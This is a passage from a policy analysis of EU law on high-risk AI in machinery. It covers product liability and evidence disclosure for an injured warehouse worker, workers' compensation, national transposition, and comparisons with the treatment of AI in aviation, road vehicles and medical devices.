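Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), by Aida Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute, says access requests are often the only way workers can find out how employers use their data. It criticises a separate Commission proposal that would let companies refuse requests that are repetitive or would take disproportionate effort. Under the proposal, information would also no longer count as personal data for a company that cannot identify the person. A truck maker with unnamed images from a warehouse might then reject the colleague's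 request, even if the employer could recognise the person at once.

The colleague would need to sue to get technical evidence. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. Article 9 requires the manufacturer, once sued, to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal if the colleague has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help the colleague if the evidence is a file of confidence scores.

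The manufacturer might object that machinery law requires the record of safety decisions "exclusively" for authorities. The colleague could reply that the word limits only why the data must be recorded and does not stop a court from using existing data. The reply seems stronger because Article 9 contains no exception for such records, but neither law settles the point.

This right to disclosure also covers only the defendant's evidence. If the log is on the truck and the colleague has sued only the manufacturer, national procedural law would decide whether the employer must hand it over. The AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 would have let courts order users of high-risk AI, such as the employer, to disclose evidence as well, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist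 and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, who had helped to negotiate the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. This reply is weak for machinery, because the Digital Omnibus stopped most of that rulebook from applying directly to high-risk AI in machines.

#### How long the evidence lasts

Some evidence may disappear long before the deadline for a claim. In the table's example, the manufacturer updated the truck's safety software in May 2027, a month before the accident.

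| Evidence or deadline | Period | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Record of safety decisions, if the AI is self-evolving | One year from collection | June 2028 |
| Normal deadline for suing | Three years from when the colleague knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company | June 2030 at the earliest |
| Log of the software update | Five years from upload | May 2032 |
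| Technical documentation | At least ten years from placing on the market | March 2037 |
| End of the right to compensation, if nobody has sued | Ten years from placing on the market | March 2037 |

If the colleague sues in 2029, the manufacturer may already have lawfully deleted the accident record. A court would probably not penalise it for failing to disclose evidence it no longer has. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be even less suitable for such claims. The Commission could solve this in the delegated act by requiring manufacturers to keep records of serious accidents for longer. In the meantime, a union can help by asking the employer and manufacturer, as soon as an accident happens, to keep the data.

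### Proving that the brake was defective

The European Union's new directive expressly treats software as a product. The colleague can sue the truck maker and the supplier of any defective AI component that made the truck defective. This liability gives suppliers a reason to share information with truck makers, even though Article 25 of the AI Act no longer requires them to do so for machinery.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including any failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" to fulfil that purpose. That description fits an emergency brake, but a single failure to detect a person does not automatically prove a defect. The manufacturer could point to instructions that warned of poor detection in dim light. The colleague could reply that pedestrians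 in a warehouse never see those instructions and cannot choose which truck approaches them.

The colleague must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The truck breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk that caused the injury.
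- An obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use caused the injury.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the colleague only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The manufacturer can rebut every presumption.

The Commission's delegated act matters for compensation as well as prevention, because a breach of safety requirements raises a presumption that the product is defective. Under the directive's recitals, such breaches include the lack of a logging function required by law. If the act requires logs and the truck has none, the colleague could therefore benefit from the presumption. The colleague would not have this advantage if the law did not require logs, as under the narrow reading of "self-evolving". This is a stronger reason to worry about missing records than the one in the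 commentary, because the same gap in the law removes both the evidence and a legal remedy for its absence.

Even with a proven defect, the manufacturer might show that the truck was too close to stop in time. Perfect detection might still have made the injury less severe, however. Logs with exact times would help the court decide and could help either side.

The directive also prevents the manufacturer from reducing its liability on the grounds that the driver reacted slowly or the employer designed the aisle badly. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce it. On compensation, this is close to Ståhl and Romani's principle that responsibility should stay with those who create a new risk. But in the near miss they describe, nobody would have a claim unless it caused medically recognised psychological harm or other damage that the directive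 covers.

### Workers' compensation

Most injured workers first turn to national workers' compensation, which the directive leaves in place. In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays for treatment and lost earnings without proof of fault. In return, workers generally cannot sue their employer or a colleague unless the defendant caused the accident intentionally. They can still sue an outside manufacturer, for example for pain and suffering, which the insurance does not cover.

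The insurer takes over the worker's claim against the manufacturer up to the amount it pays, which the directive allows. Insurers may be better placed than individual workers to use the new rules because they have lawyers and technical experts and may see several accidents with the same truck model.

When an employer is partly to blame but the law protects it from claims, German courts have limited an outside party's liability to that party's own share. The directive forbids reducing a manufacturer's liability because of a third party's conduct, but it does not affect national rules on recourse between those responsible. Courts may have to decide whether the German approach is still compatible with the directive.

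### Transposition of the new directive

The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered products marketed after that date and the old directive covered those marketed before it, so neither covered products marketed on 9 December itself. The EU corrected this in May 2026. The cutoff applies to each truck individually, so identical trucks sold a day apart can fall under different rules.

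Member States also have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Another twelve had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

On 1 December, Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new product liability law would cover software and AI systems from 9 December. Sweden is set to be slightly late. A parliamentary committee there backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

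A delay can matter to an injured worker because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country without a new law, courts must interpret existing rules in line with the directive as far as possible, but they cannot always create a new right to disclosure this way. A worker who loses compensation as a result may be able to sue the state for damages in a second lawsuit.

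National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that the proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. Finland will hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered when they sold the product, while Germany will generally still allow manufacturers to use this as a defence. Workers in different countries with the same injury from the same model of truck could therefore have different chances of compensation.

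## How aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices are treated

The EU had to choose between the AI Act and sector law for other products before it did for machinery. Civil aviation and road vehicles have been in Section B since the AI Act was adopted in 2024. Medical devices are still in Section A, but the Commission has proposed moving them to Section B. If sector law tends to weaken or delay AI rules, these sectors should show some sign of it.

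Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain transport rules. Under the European Union's amending regulation, these articles have applied only since 27 July 2026, a few days earlier than originally planned. Aviation and vehicle regulators had no obligation to reflect the AI Act before then, so anything they did was voluntary. Section A products do not have to meet the requirements until August 2028 either, so no Section B sector is late yet.

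### Civil aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs and drafts technical rules for the sector. It began working on AI before the AI Act existed. Its current AI roadmap dates from May 2023 and its second set of AI guidance from March 2024 (EASA, 2026). On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15).

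AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first of two stages, with three months for comments. A second proposal, for individual fields of aviation, was to follow in 2026. EASA's paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 lists the agency's recent work but mentions neither a second proposal nor final specifications. It does list a new June 2026 draft of the guidance, which EASA says covers further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

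The content of EASA's framework is close to the AI Act's. Much like Article 10, it calls for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on whether the data are representative. It also covers robustness, transparency and human oversight, the subjects of Articles 13 to 15. On oversight, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", a warning that applies equally to a forklift driver who has to notice that an AI brake has failed. The framework even includes fairness and non-discrimination, which the machinery mandate can hardly cover unless bias causes physical harm.

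EASA adjusts its demands to how much people rely on the AI. If someone fully and independently verifies an AI tool's output, the tool may not need to be qualified. The same reasoning applies to a path planner in a robot that has a separate safety controller.

The aviation clause does not cover the AI Act's duties on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, because they are not in Chapter III, Section 2. This matters less than it would for machinery, because Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 already requires people in aviation, including pilots and engineers, to report many safety occurrences within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt.

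None of this is binding yet. Even once final, EASA's specifications would normally bind a company only when EASA uses them to certify its product, unlike the requirements in Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's clause is addressed to the Commission, which adopts the binding aviation rules.

#### The new aviation clauses

Article 2 of the amending regulation, reprinted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, adds nearly identical paragraphs to seven articles of the EU's main aviation safety law. They require the Commission to consider the AI Act's requirements when it writes rules for AI systems that are safety components. The 2024 Act had applied this duty to airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, and the new paragraphs extend it to aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. It now covers rules for AI that detects debris on a runway,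 for example, if the system is a safety component.

Recital 44 calls this a technical correction. It also says that the requirements should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and procedures, and that the Commission should consider the sector's particular features. EASA can therefore adapt the AI Act's requirements considerably.

EASA has nevertheless chosen a general approach within its own sector. It told the trade publication Halldale that the most significant change in its proposal was a framework for trustworthy AI covering all fields of aviation (*Navigating the Runway*). This gives some support to the unions' preference for common AI rules, because a regulator with specialists in each field still concluded that many AI problems were the same in the cockpit and the control tower.

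### Road vehicles

The AI Act added similar clauses to two laws on cars, vans, lorries and buses. In Regulation (EU) 2018/858, on type-approval, the clause applies when the Commission updates the list of rules that vehicles must meet. In Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on vehicle safety, it applies to technical rules for automated vehicles. Unlike EASA in aviation, the Commission does not appear to have adopted or proposed a vehicle measure specifically in response to the AI Act.

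Under Article 2(2) of the AI Act, the high-risk obligations do not apply directly to components that fall under type-approval law. Manufacturers of these components will have to meet such requirements only once vehicle law contains them, and no date exists for that. Even specialists can find this arrangement confusing. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk obligations take effect for "vehicle safety components".

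Vehicle law has rules on automated driving that predate the AI Act. In August 2022 the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles, initially for approvals in small series. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, record data, monitor their vehicles in use and report safety-critical occurrences. These duties resemble Articles 12, 17, 72 and 73 of the AI Act. The regulation has no detailed quality criteria for training data like those in Article 10.

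#### The emergency brake in a van

The closest road equivalent to the forklift example is the automatic emergency brake in a car or van. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the EU must have one that can respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle, an approval authority must confirm that it meets the rules. The tests include driving the vehicle towards a pedestrian dummy that crosses the track at walking pace.

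A van and a forklift may work in the same loading yard, but only the van's brake has to pass this test. The difference comes from vehicle law, which protects pedestrians here by requiring the brake to achieve a result, whatever kind of software it uses. The AI Act does not create the difference, because the clause it added to the vehicle safety law covers automated vehicles and hardly applies to the brake of a van with a driver.

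Like any fixed test, the van's test covers only some situations. A brake that stops for a walking dummy may still fail to stop for someone kneeling beside a pallet. For machinery, the Commission could require both suitable data and a minimum test result, and the vehicle rules show that authorities can check performance before sale.

Cars and vans must also have an event data recorder, which stores information such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. An investigator could use it to find out whether the vehicle braked, but not why a camera missed a person. A near miss would normally leave no record, so even the rules for this sector would not fully solve the problem in Ståhl and Romani's story.

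### The wording compared with machinery

The table compares the Commission's duties in the four sectors. Its last column shows the Commission's proposal for medical devices, which is not yet law.

| | Aviation | Road vehicles | Machinery | Medical devices (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission adopt AI rules? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Role of the AI Act's requirements | "Taken into account" | "Taken into account" | "Reflected", with consistent protection | Taken into account |
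| AI Act articles named | 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 | 8 to 15, 17, 19, 72 and 73 | 8 to 15 |
| Deadline | None | None | 2 August 2028 | None |

A duty to take something into account mainly requires the Commission to consider it. The Commission could examine Article 12 of the AI Act, decide that flight recorders already serve the purpose, and add no requirement for AI logs. A court could object if the Commission had ignored Article 12, but it would probably accept a reasoned decision to depart from it.

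The duty also begins only when the Commission adopts a measure on AI safety components. If the Commission never adopts one, it does not breach the clause, and nobody can sue it for failing to act. Under Recital 27 of the amending regulation, Section B laws are expected to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but only machinery has a set date.

For machinery, the Commission must adopt an act that meets a standard, and Parliament, the Council or a court can check the act against that standard. The mandate also includes duties that continue after sale. Lawmakers could have used the aviation wording for machinery but did not, which weakens the case that they treated the move as a simple exemption.

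The aviation clause covers AI systems that are safety components, whereas the machinery mandate covers only those that are also high-risk. An aviation regulator can therefore consider the AI Act's requirements without first settling a dispute like the one over "self-evolving" models.

### Medical devices

Medical devices show how a sector can stay in Section A without having to meet every duty twice. For software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans, for example, EU device law already requires the manufacturer to have a quality management system, evaluate the software clinically, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act overlaps with much of this.

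The Act as adopted in 2024 already removed one overlap with medical device law. Under Article 73(10), device makers report a serious incident under the AI Act only if it involves a breach of fundamental rights, and other serious incidents fall under device law.

#### Limiting duties that overlap

The new Article 2(13) contains the May compromise on equivalent protection for Section A products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where it limits duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act because sector law protects people at least as well as those duties do.

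For the stroke software, the Commission might decide that device law already covers most of Article 17, on quality management. Article 10 would be harder to set aside, because device law has no similarly detailed rules on training data. The manufacturer would then keep one quality system but still have to show that its training scans represent the patients on whom doctors use the software. Articles 72 and 73 are outside the procedure, so the Commission cannot use it to limit monitoring or incident reporting.

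The guidelines on merging AI Act procedures with those of Section A laws are due by 1 August 2027. They can help device makers avoid repeated work, but they cannot remove a duty, as the delegated acts can.

The most important difference from machinery is that if the Commission does nothing under Article 2(13), the AI Act's duties remain in full and the delay burdens manufacturers. Inaction on the machinery mandate instead leaves workers to bear the risk, because no new AI requirements apply. Industry therefore has a strong reason to press for prompt action on Section A products, but some machine makers may be content to wait.

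Section A companies should also have more notice than machine makers. Even if the Commission adopts an act on the last permitted day and the objection period lasts the full six months, they would know the result by February 2028, six months before the high-risk duties begin.

#### The revision of device law

This arrangement may not last for devices. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the two device regulations, one on medical devices and one on in vitro diagnostics. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend Annex I of the AI Act to move both device laws from Section A to Section B.

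The Commission again cited overlap as its reason. According to Osborne Clarke, it wanted uniform rules and a leaner, cheaper framework for devices with AI. But the draft recital quoted by CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, says only that the Commission "may" set specific AI requirements where needed, taking Articles 8 to 15 into account. The Commission could therefore decide not to set any. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, similarly describes a power to adopt rules in the future.

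In March 2026 Parliament wanted to use the Digital Omnibus to move medical devices to Section B, as part of a wider plan for that section. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would still be called high-risk but would no longer face meaningful high-risk obligations. The warning overstated the effect of Parliament's text, which would have written the AI Act's core requirements into device law. It fits the Commission's December proposal much better, because that proposal would remove the direct requirements without guaranteeing a replacement.

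The May deal kept medical devices in Section A, but the separate revision continued. In September the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "sector exit" from the AI Act. The association has expertise in strict rules but also an interest in them, because the German testing organisations it represents earn money from independent checks.

Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reported that Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December. The committee seems to have kept the move to Section B. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* says the committee's text largely retains the Commission's proposal, and the TÜV-Verband criticised the text for exemptions from the AI Act. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de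 los reglamentos* (2026) announced a December vote in Parliament. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final text. In July, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) said those talks were expected to start around the end of the year at the earliest.

For now, medical devices remain in Section A. If the revision takes effect before August 2028 and keeps the move out of Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply to them directly, and the Commission's work on equivalent protection for devices would lose most of its purpose. Parliament and the Council could still copy the machinery wording and add a duty to act, a required level of protection and a deadline.

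### Why aviation is an imperfect guide to machinery

Aviation is the best evidence that a sector regulator can take the AI Act seriously without being directly subject to it. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, drafted rules on data, transparency and oversight before it was required to, but it works under conditions that the machinery sector lacks.

| | Civil aviation | Road vehicles | Machinery |
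|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a new design? | EASA, in most cases | A national approval authority | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body for some products |
| What if no rule covers a new technology? | EASA can set special conditions | The manufacturer can seek an exemption by proving equal safety | The manufacturer can sell the product if it meets the general requirements |
| Does EU law require independent accident investigations? | Yes, including for serious incidents | No | No |

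The second row matters most. Even while EASA's AI rules are unfinished, an airline cannot use an AI system that flies an aircraft until the manufacturer has convinced EASA that the design is safe. A missing rule therefore tends to keep the product off the market. A forklift maker that is allowed to assess its own truck can sell it even when a rule is missing. Weak wording in the law is therefore less dangerous in aviation than in machinery, which needs the stronger mandate.

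People in aviation also learn more from failures. Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 requires an independent authority to investigate accidents and serious incidents, which can include near collisions. Investigators have immediate access to the flight recorders and publish their findings. If Ståhl and Romani's near miss had involved two airliners, outside investigators would probably have examined it. In a warehouse, the driver and a supervisor may be the only people who ever discuss it.

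EASA took about two and a half years to get from its 2023 roadmap to a first proposal, and more than a year later it does not appear to have finished the detailed specifications. The Commission has only two years to produce binding requirements for machinery, and there is no agency like EASA for machines. Its task is easier in one way, because it can start from the text of the AI Act and leave the detail to standards. The delegated act could therefore be ready on time while the standards needed to apply it come later, as happened with the AI Act.

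The comparison with medical devices has a similar limit. If stroke software left Section A, its manufacturer would still have to run a quality system and report serious incidents, because device law requires both. Many machine makers have no such duties. Leaving Section A can therefore reduce protection for workers more than for patients, unless the delegated act adds the duties that machinery law lacks.

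EASA's proposal is more useful to machinery as a model for the content of its rules. Manufacturers may argue that rules on training data belong in a general AI law rather than in product law. But EASA has drafted such rules for aviation, where safety standards are very demanding, so the Commission would need a better reason than that to leave them out of the delegated act.
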